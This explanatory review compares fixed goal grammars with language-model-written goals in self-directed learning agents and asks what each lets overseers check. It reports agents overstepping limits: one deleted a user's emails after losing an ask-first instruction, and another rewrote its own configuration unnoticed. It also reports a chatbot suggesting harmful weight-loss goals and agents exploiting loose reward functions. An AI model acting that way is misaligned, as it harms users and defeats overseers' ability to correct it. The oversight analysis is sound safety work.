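# Fixed Goal Grammars and Free-Text Goals in Self-Directed AI Agents: What Each Allows Overseers to Check

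## Agents that set their own goals

An autotelic agent is a learning agent that generates its own goals, pursues them and judges for itself whether it has reached them. The name comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). Many of these agents run in simulations, such as a two-dimensional playground or a text game set in a kitchen. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) also cites physical robots that picked their own goals and learned complex skills like tool use in a few dozen hours.

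*Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces the idea of agents that set their own goals back to the curiosity methods of the early 1990s, which gave an agent extra reward for prediction errors or for learning progress. It follows the idea through to recent systems in which a language model (a program that writes ordinary text) makes up the training problems. Some designs build every goal from a small fixed vocabulary, while others let a language model write any sentence as a goal.

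### Reinforcement learning with many goals

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which changes the state, and a reward function assigns the result a number. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the simplest case an engineer writes one reward function for one task, such as +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing it, and the agent learns only that task.

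An agent that learns many tasks needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a situation and a goal and returns an action. In the same kitchen, the agent moves differently when the goal is "open the fridge" than when it is "wash the mug". The reward function must also take the goal as an input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a goal as a compact representation, such as a code or a sentence, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. A sentence alone is not a goal under this definition, because training also requires a way to determine when the agent has succeeded.

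What makes the agent autotelic is that it also picks the goal. For a kitchen robot, one turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The goal generator, the part of the agent that proposes the next goal, takes the starting situation and returns "put the mug in the dishwasher". The set of all goals it could ever propose is the goal space.
2. The goal-conditioned policy drives the arm for a fixed time, and a memory stores every state and action.
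3. The reward function compares the outcome with the goal and returns, in the simplest version, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, so that actions which led to reward under this goal become more likely under it, and the loop starts again.

Colas and colleagues' survey describes the fullest version, in which the agent uses step 4 to update its policy and also how it represents goals, how it selects them and how its reward function scores them. Someone who inspected the reward function at the start of such a run could find a different one a week later.

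A generator that chooses goals at random wastes time, since some goals are trivial and others out of reach. A common remedy is to favour goals on which the agent's performance is changing. The agent that Gaven and colleagues built estimates its chance of success at each goal g twice, once with its current estimator and once with an older copy, and mostly samples goals in proportion to the gap, |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|. Goals that it always or never reaches score near zero. Because the formula uses the absolute value, the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse. The formula doesn't take into account whether a goal is acceptable, so a robot that was improving equally fast at sorting cutlery and at opening the medicine cabinet would practise both equally often.

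### Relabelling

Early in training, a robot fails at nearly everything, and it learns very little when every attempt earns a reward of 0. Relabelling gives it successes to learn from by treating what it achieved by accident as if that had been the goal. Suppose the robot tries to put a mug in the dishwasher but leaves it in the sink. The same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been "put the mug in the sink", so the training program stores the attempt a second time under that goal, with a reward of 1.

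*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of relabelling that most later work uses. The test case was a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, which the agent flips one at a time until the row matches a target. Every step that misses the target scores −1. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent flipping at random will in practice never hit the right one. The standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved the puzzle up to 50.

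Changing the goal after the agent has acted is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent takes, not how the world responds to them. A mug falls the same way whatever the robot was trying to do. The method requires a learning algorithm that can learn from actions taken under a different goal, and a way to tell which goal an outcome satisfies. Identifying that goal is easy when goals are positions on a table, since the object's final position is the goal it reached. When goals are sentences, a person or program has to write a description of the outcome.

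*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, an agent that acts in a playground environment. A hand-written program acts as a caregiver and describes how each of the agent's attempts ended. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for this instead. The model receives the record of an attempt in a text-based kitchen and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not it had been trying to achieve them.

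Relabelling matters for oversight because it is a second way for goals to enter the agent's training. If the robot knocks a glass off the counter, a relabeller may truthfully write "smash a glass", and the memory then holds a rewarded example of how to do it. A person who checked only the goal generator's proposals would miss this goal, because the generator never proposed it.

Relabelling also works differently when the goal space is a finite list. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for a survival game on 512 goals and used each experience to learn about all of them. Their network returns its estimates for every goal at once, which ran 264 times faster than copying each experience once per goal and only 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time. The method needs a fixed set of goals to assign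 outputs to, so a list has some advantages for training as well as for checking.

### Why let an agent choose

In ordinary multi-goal training, an engineer writes the goals and their reward functions in advance, so the agent practises only what the engineer thought of. But a household robot will meet kitchens that its designers never saw. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into two phases. In the first, the robot explores with no assigned task. In the second, a user gives it tasks drawn from everything the environment allows, and its average performance on them measures how well it used the first phase. Because the robot isn't told these tasks in advance, it has to choose what to practise. Some skills can be learned only through simpler ones, and an agent that can tell where it is improving can order its own practice without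 an engineer's help.

Baldassarre and colleagues also write that robots of this kind keep pursuing anything that surprises them, and may learn a great deal that no user wants. The robots may also search inside a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. These cases are hypothetical, but each follows directly from rewarding a machine for exploring. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) go further in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, writing that an agent that decided everything alone, with no regard for people's needs, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose that agents still choose their own goals, but that people influence the choice by teaching them.

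Language models learn from human writing, which gives some reason to hope that they would choose goals with human judgement, but designers had been relying on this resemblance without checking it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game where players choose which of six potions to learn to brew. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. The game is far simpler than a real kitchen, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the main comparison.

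### Why goals come in words

A goal can be a set of coordinates or a picture of the scene the agent should bring about. But a picture specifies every detail, including irrelevant ones. An instruction such as "Wash up the dishes" can be satisfied by kitchens that differ in many other ways, and any one of those kitchens can also satisfy many other instructions. Language can also express goals that a single picture can't show, such as opening one door after another.

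IMAGINE forms new goals by recombining words. When two sentences differ by a single word, as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" do, it treats the differing words as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a goal nobody has described to it. The same method also produces "grow red lamp", which is grammatical but impossible. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) argues that inventing goals this way is far easier with sentences than with raw movements and sensations, and that language also passes on human norms and interests. It also warns that language models contain false information and harmful biases, which an agent relying on one could act on.

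Goals written as sentences appeal to overseers because people can read them. A householder can understand "put the knife in the cutlery drawer" more easily than a list of target coordinates. But the agent is trained on its reward function, and reading the goal doesn't show how that function scores behaviour. In IMAGINE, the reward function is a neural network that learned from the caregiver's descriptions; in the text kitchen, it is a language model's judgment of what happened. A robot given the goal "tidy the table" could learn to sweep the plates onto the floor if its reward function counted any bare table as tidy.

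### Where an overseer can act

The loop offers three openings: the goal space before the run, each goal as the generator proposes it, and the agent's behaviour afterwards.

Acting on the goal space means deciding in advance which goals the robot can set itself. A designer can leave "knife" out of the vocabulary, or review every possible goal and remove some. Users can also help narrow the goals. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a method called Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning, in which a person states a purpose aloud, a language model identifies the relevant objects in the scene, and the robot then invents tasks involving those objects. The method is meant to save learning time, and it would be only a partial safeguard, because a robot limited to tasks involving fruit could still learn to throw it.

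A person or a program can review each goal the generator proposes and approve or reject it before the policy acts on it. One difficulty is volume. The text-kitchen agent of Colas and colleagues makes 4,000 practice attempts before its language model starts composing new goals, and a person who spent thirty seconds on each would need 33 hours. Another difficulty is that a goal's wording may not show the context that makes it harmful. Molinaro and colleagues cite Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association suspended after it began suggesting weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Many people set themselves such goals, so a reviewer who saw only the wording might have approved them.

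Watching behaviour can catch what both of the earlier checks miss, including the swept plates. Overseers can watch while the agent acts, checking that it keeps to rules that must always hold. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls such rules invariant goals and separates them from transient goals, which drive an agent towards a target. "Never leave the stove on unattended" is an invariant goal. Overseers can also review the records later and remove a skill. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that overseers can never stop watching open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. One inspection is not enough because an early product may fall below the accepted level of risk and a later one exceed it.

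Their examples show the risk of relying on behaviour alone. One software agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another added new instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour. The first agent was pursuing a task it already had, so its case is weak evidence about self-chosen goals, but late discovery would do as much harm with self-chosen goals as with assigned ones. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) had already asked, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, whether people can predictably control the creativity of such systems.

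How much overseers can check at each opportunity depends on where the agent's goals come from. A kitchen robot, for example, could take its goals from a list of eight verbs and thirty objects, and one person could read all 240 combinations in an afternoon. It could instead take them from a language model, which might propose "lay the table so that a left-handed guest is comfortable" but might also propose something that nobody thought to forbid. Does the list rule out abilities worth having, and would an owner who chose the language model lose a check that no later inspection can replace?

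## Goals built from a fixed grammar

A goal grammar is a fixed vocabulary with rules for combining its words into goals. The kitchen robot with eight verbs and thirty objects has a very simple one, in which every goal is a verb followed by an object. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Deep Goal Reasoning* (2020) gives the usual formal definition of a grammar, which has four parts:

- terminal symbols, the words that appear in finished goals, such as "wash" and "mug";
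- nonterminal symbols, placeholders such as VERB and OBJECT that never appear in a finished goal;
- production rules, which replace a placeholder with words or with further placeholders;
- a start symbol, here GOAL, where every derivation begins.

For the robot, GOAL becomes "VERB the OBJECT", then "wash the OBJECT", then "wash the mug". A pattern with open slots, like "VERB the OBJECT", is a template. A sentence counts as a goal only if some series of replacements produces it, so a program can check whether a sentence is a valid goal before the robot moves. The grammars in that paper are context-sensitive, which means a replacement can depend on the symbols next to the placeholder, so a designer could allow "fridge" but not "spoon" after "open the".

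### Lists, finite grammars and recursion

In a plain list, each goal is a separate entry, so the designer can remove "heat the spray can" and keep "heat the soup". A finite grammar generates goals by combining words. A template whose slots take n₁, n₂, … words yields n₁ × n₂ × … goals, which is how 38 words give the robot its 240 goals. A ninth verb would add thirty goals at once, probably including some that the designer never considered.

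A grammar is recursive when a placeholder can reappear inside its own replacement. Suppose the robot's designer adds the rule that GOAL can become "GOAL then GOAL". The robot now has 240 one-step goals, 57,600 two-step goals and 13,824,000 three-step goals. Because a goal can have any number of steps, a few dozen words produce infinitely many goals. The instructions in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) have this structure, because their connectors can join compound instructions as well as simple ones.

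Designers can make such a grammar finite again by limiting how often the rule applies. *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for training agents to follow instructions in a grid of rooms, permits only one "then" or "after" per instruction and allows "and" only in instructions that contain one of those words. The limits keep each sentence readable, but the language still contains 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. Reading one every second would take almost 800 billion years, so this goal space is finite but not enumerable in practice, meaning it is too large for people to write out in full and read. BabyAI also includes a program that checks whether the agent's actions fulfilled an instruction. Reaching any red door, for instance, satisfies "go to a red door".

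### The Playground world

IMAGINE, the agent that recombines words into new goals, operates in a much smaller environment called Playground. The agent is a disc with a gripper that can move around a flat square and grasp and release objects. Each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, water and food. Every object is a shade of red, blue or green. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only when it brings them water, and furniture never grows.

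Every goal starts with one of three predicates (words for what should happen): go, grasp or grow.

| Template | Example | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| go + zone | go bottom left | 9 |
| grasp + colour or "any" + object or category | grasp red cow | 148 |
| grasp any + colour + thing | grasp any blue thing | 3 |
| grow + colour or "any" + living thing or category | grow green animal | 92 |
| grow any + colour + thing | grow any red thing | 3 |

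Multiplying out the published word lists gives counts that add up to 255, while Colas and colleagues report 256 achievable goals. The grammar leaves out impossible goals such as "grow red lamp".

The agent doesn't receive this grammar. It starts with no goals expressed in words and learns them from a simulated partner, the hand-written caregiver program.

### The partner and the learned reward function

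Before each attempt, the agent announces its goal and the partner arranges the scene to make the goal achievable. For "grow red cow", the partner puts in a red cow and some food or water, and fills the remaining place with a random object. After the attempt, the partner describes what happened, for example "you grasp red cow". The agent drops the "you" and adds "grasp red cow" to the goals it can choose.

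The partner never says 64 of the 256 sentences, including all those that name a plant after "grow" and all those that contain the word "flower". Colas and colleagues held back the 64 sentences to test whether the agent could reach goals that nobody had taught it.

Each description also trains the reward function's neural network, as an example of success in the scene that prompted it. Every other goal the agent has heard of so far counts as a failure in that scene, so a partner that left out a true description would teach the network that it was false. The network examines the objects one by one and returns 1 if any of them satisfies the goal. This helps it interpret new combinations. For example, it can learn "red" from red cows and "tree" from green trees, and then recognize a red tree.

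Colas and colleagues tested the reward network separately on recorded attempts, using the F₁ score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The network scored 0.98 on the taught sentences and 0.64 on the untaught ones. The agent's rewards are therefore less accurate when it practises goals it invented itself.

### Inventing goals by swapping words

Suppose the partner has so far produced four descriptions, in this order:

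1. grasp red cow
2. grow red cow
3. grasp blue chair
4. grasp red chair

IMAGINE's word-swapping procedure stores the first sentence as a pattern. The second differs from it by one word, so "grasp" and "grow" become interchangeable. The third differs from the stored pattern by two words, so it becomes a second pattern. The fourth differs from each pattern by one word, so "cow" becomes interchangeable with "chair", and "red" with "blue".

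The procedure then changes one word at a time in each pattern and discards any sentence the agent has already heard. The two new goals that remain are "grasp blue cow", which is possible, and "grow blue chair", which is not.

This procedure uses neither the grammar of Playground nor the meanings of the words. When Colas and colleagues applied it to everything the partner can say, it produced 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 were achievable goals from the held-back set, and another 56 were about growing furniture, water or food. Twelve named zones in a form the partner never uses, such as "go left top", and the other 12 broke the grammar, such as "grasp red blue thing". The paper reports that 45 per cent of the new sentences were achievable goals, but 56 out of 136 is 41 per cent.

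### Results

Once it is allowed to invent goals, the agent draws equally on heard and invented goals. Averaged over ten training runs, agents that used both kinds reached the untaught goals in 76 per cent of attempts, against 51 per cent for agents that practised only the goals they had heard. IMAGINE succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts at taught goals.

The plant-growing goals show where the gain came from. The partner describes growing animals but never names a plant that has grown. Before the agents began inventing goals, they brought food as often as water when asked to grow a plant, as they would for an animal. Then they began setting themselves goals like "grow green tree". Their reward function returned 1 only when they brought water, and over time they brought more of it, correcting their mistake without any outside feedback on it.

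The improvement from inventing goals depended on the policy's design. In IMAGINE the policy, like the reward function, processes each object separately. When Colas and colleagues replaced this policy with a network that processed the whole scene at once, success on untaught goals fell to about 16 per cent, and inventing goals no longer made a significant difference.

They also varied the invented goals, measuring coverage (the share of the 64 held-back goals that the agent invents) and precision (the share of invented goals that are achievable). The swapping procedure covers 87.5 per cent of the held-back goals. With half that coverage, agents still did significantly better than agents that invented nothing. Lowering precision did more harm. When random strings of words were mixed in, agents did no better on untaught goals than agents that invented nothing. A perfect set of invented goals,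 containing all 64 held-back sentences and nothing else, did about as well as the ordinary procedure, so the unachievable goals that swapping normally produces do little harm.

In the halved-coverage experiment, agents did as well on plant-growing goals they had never invented as on similar ones they had practised. Overseers therefore can't rely on deleting a goal from practice to remove the skill, at least when closely related goals remain. An agent that lost "grow red rose" but kept "grow blue rose" could probably still grow a red rose when asked.

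### What the partner controls

IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words in the partner's descriptions, so it can't introduce a word the partner hasn't used. The eight held-back goals it never invents are exactly those containing "flower", a word the partner doesn't use. Whoever writes the descriptions can therefore keep a word out of every goal the agent sets itself by leaving it out of the descriptions, without having to foresee the sentences it might appear in.

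Leaving a word out of the grammar doesn't keep the agent away from the object it names. An agent taught the goal "Grasp any red thing" can achieve it by grasping a red flower. A household robot that had never been taught the word "knife" could still practise "pick up any metal thing" in the cutlery drawer. A designer would therefore have to check the general words as well as the dangerous ones.

The partner has much less control over how the agent combines its words. No description mentions growing furniture, and the grammar rules it out, yet IMAGINE agents carried food and water to pieces of furniture. Colas and colleagues liken this to a child feeding a doll. Their comparison of methods links the behaviour to the invented goals, because agents with the perfect set, which contains no furniture goals, showed no such increase in bringing supplies to furniture or to other supplies.

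In Playground this is harmless, since the chair stays the same size, but the same procedure might be dangerous in a kitchen. From "wipe the pan", "heat the pan" and "wipe the spray can", a robot would derive "heat the spray can". An overseer could approve the first three descriptions and never see the fourth. Because the vocabulary is closed, though, the overseer could run the swaps in advance and read the results, much as Colas and colleagues printed their full list of invented goals.

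The partner also doesn't have to be present throughout training. In one variation, it described outcomes only during the first tenth of training, and agents that invented goals still did better on the untaught goals than agents that had a partner throughout but invented nothing. For the other nine tenths, the agents that invented goals received no descriptions and used only a network they had trained themselves to determine whether they had succeeded.

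### Goals built from relations between objects

A goal grammar can produce binary codes instead of sentences. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes DECSTR, a simulated robot arm that moves three blocks. Its goals use two relations, "close" and "above". Three pairs of blocks can be close, and there are six possible "above" relations because order matters. Each goal is a row of nine ones and zeros, such as 111000100, specifying which of these relations should hold.

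Nine yes-or-no answers allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but only 35 are physically possible. DECSTR chooses its goals only from arrangements it has already produced, so it never sets itself an impossible one, and nobody has to work out the 35 in advance. It learned to reach all 35. Its reward function is also much simpler than IMAGINE's. It returns 1 when the nine current answers match the nine in the goal. Akakzia and colleagues argue that choosing relations takes less expertise than writing out goals with a reward function for each.

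Under this restriction, the agent can aim only for what it has already come across by accident. To help, a simulated partner sometimes starts the scene with two or three blocks already stacked. Sigaud and colleagues point out that language plays no part while DECSTR is learning its skills, so the partner can't steer the agent with words at this stage.

A second network then learns to translate 102 simple instructions, such as "get red above green", into arrangements that would satisfy them. On average, about 17 arrangements fit a given starting position and instruction. When Akakzia and colleagues gave the robot the same instruction fifty times, it produced between 8 and 23 different arrangements, depending on the instruction. Someone who approved only the instruction would be approving all of these. But DECSTR chooses one exact arrangement before it moves, and a person or program could inspect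 that too.

The nine answers leave out a great deal, including how fast the arm moves and what it knocks over on the way, so two attempts that reach the same goal can differ in ways an overseer would care about.

### Goals copied from the environment's own text

*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of a house where players can carry out school science experiments. A goal is a phrase from the simulation's description of a room, like "a substance called water". The agent has reached the goal if that exact phrase appears in the description of its surroundings. Anyone can check this rule by reading it, which isn't true of IMAGINE's neural network, but the rule doesn't depend on how the water got there.

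The simulated partner in this study recognized 14 goals, most of them steps towards freezing or boiling water. With its help, the basic agent averaged a score of 72. The researchers then let the partner report every goal the agent had achieved, relevant or not. ScienceWorld allows containers to be nested inside each other, and each nesting produces a new phrase, so the agent soon had around 50,000 goals. It scored zero on the original 14. Useful examples had become rare among thousands of trivial ones, although the researchers also stopped this run at half the usual length.

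Recursion caused this problem in practice through relabelling. The agent chose its goals from those it had already achieved, and the partner's reports kept adding to that set. A short list of recognized outcomes helped with both training and oversight.

Impossible goals did less harm. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, had warned that combining words freely creates many goals that can't be reached, and that agents must avoid wasting effort on them. In the later experiments, they gave one agent the 14 usual goals and 100 nonsense ones, each asking for a substance with a made-up name. It scored 68, not significantly different from the basic agent's 72. In IMAGINE, adding nonsense goals cancelled the benefit of imagination, but that test used goals that nobody had taught, whereas the ScienceWorld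 test used goals that the partner recognized and kept rewarding. Nonsense goals may be tolerable as long as something else supplies relevant feedback.

### Fixed goals with language-model agents

Researchers still use goals of this kind now that language models control the agents. Gaven and colleagues tested their learning-progress method in Little-Zoo, a text version of Playground in which a goal is an instruction paired with a starting scene. Of about 20 million such pairs, 80 per cent are impossible, usually because the scene lacks something the instruction requires. For instance, an agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow the plants that come earlier in the food chain. The method steers practice away from impossible goals without anyone having to label them. It was the only method tested that reached 90 per cent success in every category of goal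 without relying on experts to sort the goals into groups.

In *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a language model does the planning. Given a hard goal, it picks easier ones for a smaller network to carry out, choosing only from goals that network already achieves reliably. Each newly mastered goal becomes available as a step towards others. The plans can grow longer and more elaborate during training, but every step is a goal that existed, with its reward function, before training began.

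## Goals written freely by a language model

A language model writes text one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and picks one, so it can produce almost any sentence. To generate goals, a programmer writes a prompt (the text that the model continues) that describes the agent's situation and ends with a question such as "What do you do?" The model's continuation becomes the goal. No grammar restricts which sentences count as goals, so the goal space includes every sentence the model can write.

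Two systems from 2023 established this approach. ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models) takes its goals from a language model and scores the agent's attempts by comparing phrases. LMA3, the text-kitchen agent of Colas and colleagues, uses a language model for both the goals and the scoring. Carta and colleagues note that some later agents also create goals together with their reward functions. ELLM and LMA3 ran on models that are now several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes in the same roles.

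### ELLM's prompt and reward

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model to suggest goals meant to be varied, sensible and possible in the agent's current situation. They wanted to keep curiosity-driven agents from spending time on useless novelty, such as trying every arrangement of the furniture in a house.

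Du and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Its achievements build on one another. The agent needs a crafting table to make a wood pickaxe, and a wood pickaxe to mine stone. In the original Crafter, a single "do" action has whatever effect suits the object in front of the agent. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of a verb and a noun, so the agent could try to "drink tree" as easily as "drink water". They also made the game easier by strengthening the agent's attacks and halving the wood needed for a table, changes that didn't affect how the methods ranked.

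The prompt for Crafter has four parts:

1. a list of eight valid verbs (sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine), with an instruction to use only valid actions and objects;
2. two worked examples, which contain seven suggestions between them, such as "chop tree" and "drink water";
3. a description of the current scene, which a program compiles from the game's internal data and which covers what is in view, what the agent is carrying and whether it is hungry;
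4. the question "What do you do?"

The language model, OpenAI's Codex, outputs a short list of suggested goals. The program then deletes any that the agent has already achieved in the same attempt. Without this deletion, the agent repeated a few easy goals and explored little else.

To work out the reward, ELLM needs a description of what the agent has just done. A program that Du and colleagues call a transition captioner supplies one, such as "drink water". A small language model, SentenceBERT, then turns the caption c and each suggestion g into vectors (lists of numbers), E(c) and E(g), which point in similar directions when the phrases have similar meanings. The cosine similarity of the two phrases is

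Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖E(c)‖ is the length of the vector E(c). Identical phrases score 1. When the model has made k suggestions, the agent's reward is the highest of the k similarities if that exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. An agent that drinks when the suggestions are "drink water" and "chop tree" therefore receives 1. If the model had suggested "take a sip from the lake" instead of "drink water", the agent would receive less, or nothing if the similarity fell below T.

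Du and colleagues trained some agents with the suggestions as an input to the policy and others that received the rewards without seeing the suggestions. Both kinds explored about equally well. An agent that never sees its goals has no goal-conditioned policy, so it isn't autotelic in the full sense, and nobody can ask it to carry out a particular goal after training. The language model still shapes what such an agent learns.

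### What the model suggested

Du and colleagues sorted the suggestions into four kinds, and did the same for the goals that earned the agent a reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | mine stone, without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
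| Impossible in the game | place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

The agent learns from the goals in the last column, and almost a third of those went against common sense. Their share rose partly because the agent can't achieve impossible goals and seldom achieves goals that don't fit the situation, which leaves a larger share for the other two kinds. That alone would raise the share of senseless goals to only about 20 per cent. Judging by these figures, a senseless suggestion led to a reward roughly twice as often as a good one.

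A likely reason is that senseless goals are easy to satisfy. The program counted an action as done if the agent attempted it in front of the right object, even if the attempt had no effect. The agent could therefore achieve "mine grass" wherever it found grass, but it had to collect wood before it could achieve "make crafting table". A kitchen robot rewarded in a similar way might practise "wash the toaster" more than "bake a loaf" because the toaster is always there.

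Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with longer instructions and one worked example containing two goals. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1 per cent, and 54.8 per cent of rewarded goals went against common sense. The agent still explored about as well as before, so someone tracking only its progress in the game would not have noticed that its goals had become much worse.

With the original prompt, ELLM unlocked about six achievements per attempt, compared with fewer than three for each of three novelty-seeking methods and nine for an "oracle" agent. The oracle worked from a hand-written list of sensible goals, with a hard-coded reward function for each. One of the novelty-seeking agents earned a reward the first time in each attempt that it tried a given combination of verb and noun, even a nonsensical one such as "drink tree". Both agents effectively used fixed vocabularies, but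 only the oracle's excluded nonsensical goals. The experiment shows that a language model can handle much of the task of choosing sensible goals, but it doesn't show that free text works better than a good list.

The oracle's list also included making a wood pickaxe, a goal that the language model never suggested. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep the agent from learning a key skill. Here it also kept the agent from collecting stone or making anything from it, unless the agent made the pickaxe by accident. Reviewing the suggestions one at a time wouldn't reveal this omission, because each suggestion could be acceptable while the important one was missing.

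The practice carried over to later tasks. Du and colleagues gave new agents seven tasks, such as making a wood sword, and let the already trained agents guide their exploration. The version of ELLM that took its goals as an input did best on average, and ELLM was the only method with any success on all seven. Training the original agents further on these tasks instead worked badly for every method, including the oracle.

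A newer language model has not greatly improved these results. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 in a fast reimplementation of Crafter. ELLM scored 28.4 per cent, plain reinforcement learning 24.8 and human experts 50.5 on a measure that combines success rates across the game's 22 achievements. The gap between the two methods was smaller than the variation between runs of plain reinforcement learning, and neither method collected a diamond within five million steps. To save money, Qi and colleagues queried the model only once every 200 steps, so many of its suggestions may have been out of date by the time the agent could act on them.

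### Yes-or-no questions

ELLM also has a closed form, in which a program writes the candidate goals and the language model only accepts or rejects them. Du and colleagues used it in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot moves misplaced objects to their proper places. The program pairs every object with every possible location and asks the model about each pairing, such as whether to store a vase in the kitchen sink. A pairing becomes a goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No".

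The test covered four rooms with five misplaced objects each, and human volunteers had supplied the correct places. Depending on the room, the model rejected 88 to 94 per cent of the wrong pairings of object and place, but accepted only 50 to 88 per cent of the right ones. Some of the disagreements were matters of taste, such as the model's choice to put the vase on the living room table, which the volunteers' answers did not allow. The robot did best in the two rooms where the model recognized the most correct places, and in three of the four rooms it tidied more successfully during practice than robots trained by other methods.

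This version uses a finite goal space instead of free text, so the program can list every pairing before the robot moves. Other designs involve the same compromise.

### The effective goal space

In ELLM's open form, Codex could write any sentence as a goal, but a sentence can train the agent only if the reward function sometimes gives a reward for it, as the definition of a goal in Colas and colleagues' survey implies. The effective goal space is the set of goals that the generator can propose and the reward function can recognize as reached. If G is the goal space and R(τ, g) is the reward for an attempt τ at goal g, the effective goal space contains every g in G for which R(τ, g) is above zero for at least one attempt τ that the agent could make.

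In Crafter this set was small. The prompt listed the valid verbs, which kept most suggestions close to the game's own commands. The captioner narrowed the goals further because it described each action with one fixed phrase. Du and colleagues count 260 possible actions, but their published word lists yield only 139 distinct ones, which a person could read in about ten minutes. These consist of seven verbs combined with 19 nouns, plus six actions that take no noun, such as sleeping.

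Different sentences can still match the same caption, so the agent might earn a reward for "cut down a tree" as well as for "chop tree". But both describe the same outcome, and ELLM can't distinguish more outcomes than there are captions. One later task was to plant two plants in a row. Du and colleagues point out that no ELLM agent could have learned this in advance, because the program that captions the scene has no way to describe a row.

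The language model suggested 51 different actions during training, of which 15 were good. The agent earned rewards for 21 different actions, of which 10 were good, and six of those 10 had already appeared in the prompt's worked examples. So only four of the good goals the agent achieved came from the model alone. The model also helped by picking a suitable goal for each scene, which these counts don't measure.

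An overseer would have done better to review the captions than the suggestions. A worrying suggestion earns no reward unless a caption matches it, and every behaviour that can earn a reward has a caption on a short list. But this depends on the captions being fixed. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner that wrote whole sentences, which leaves an overseer no short list to review. It learned from 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones, and these included "You just stared at the sea."

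Colas and colleagues think the captioner fundamentally limits the variety of ELLM's goals. They add that ELLM can only reward goals whose achievement is visible in a single moment, which excludes a goal like bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. They tried to remove both limits with LMA3.

### One language model in three roles

LMA3 works in CookingWorld, a text game set in a single kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Every attempt starts with the kitchen in the same state and lasts 25 steps. At each step, the agent chooses one of the 30 to 50 commands possible at that point, such as "slice the yellow potato". LMA3 uses one language model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, in place of a list of goals and a reward function supplied by people. The model has three roles, each with its own prompt.

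As the relabeller, the language model uses the record of each attempt to describe what the agent achieved and to identify the step at which each achievement was complete. It is prompted to choose the most interesting, impressive, novel or creative achievements.

As the goal generator, the language model receives the record of the previous attempt and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It invents a larger goal and breaks it into two to four goals from that list. One of the prompt's worked examples is "do the dishes", which consists of picking up the plate, putting it in the sink and washing it. Before the generator comes into use, the agent picks at random from the goals that the relabeller has described.

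As the reward function, the language model rereads the record and decides whether the agent reached the main goal, each smaller goal and each of the relabeller's descriptions. Checking the descriptions is meant to catch achievements that the relabeller made up. The worked examples for this role include a nonsense goal, "do xx", for which the correct answer is no.

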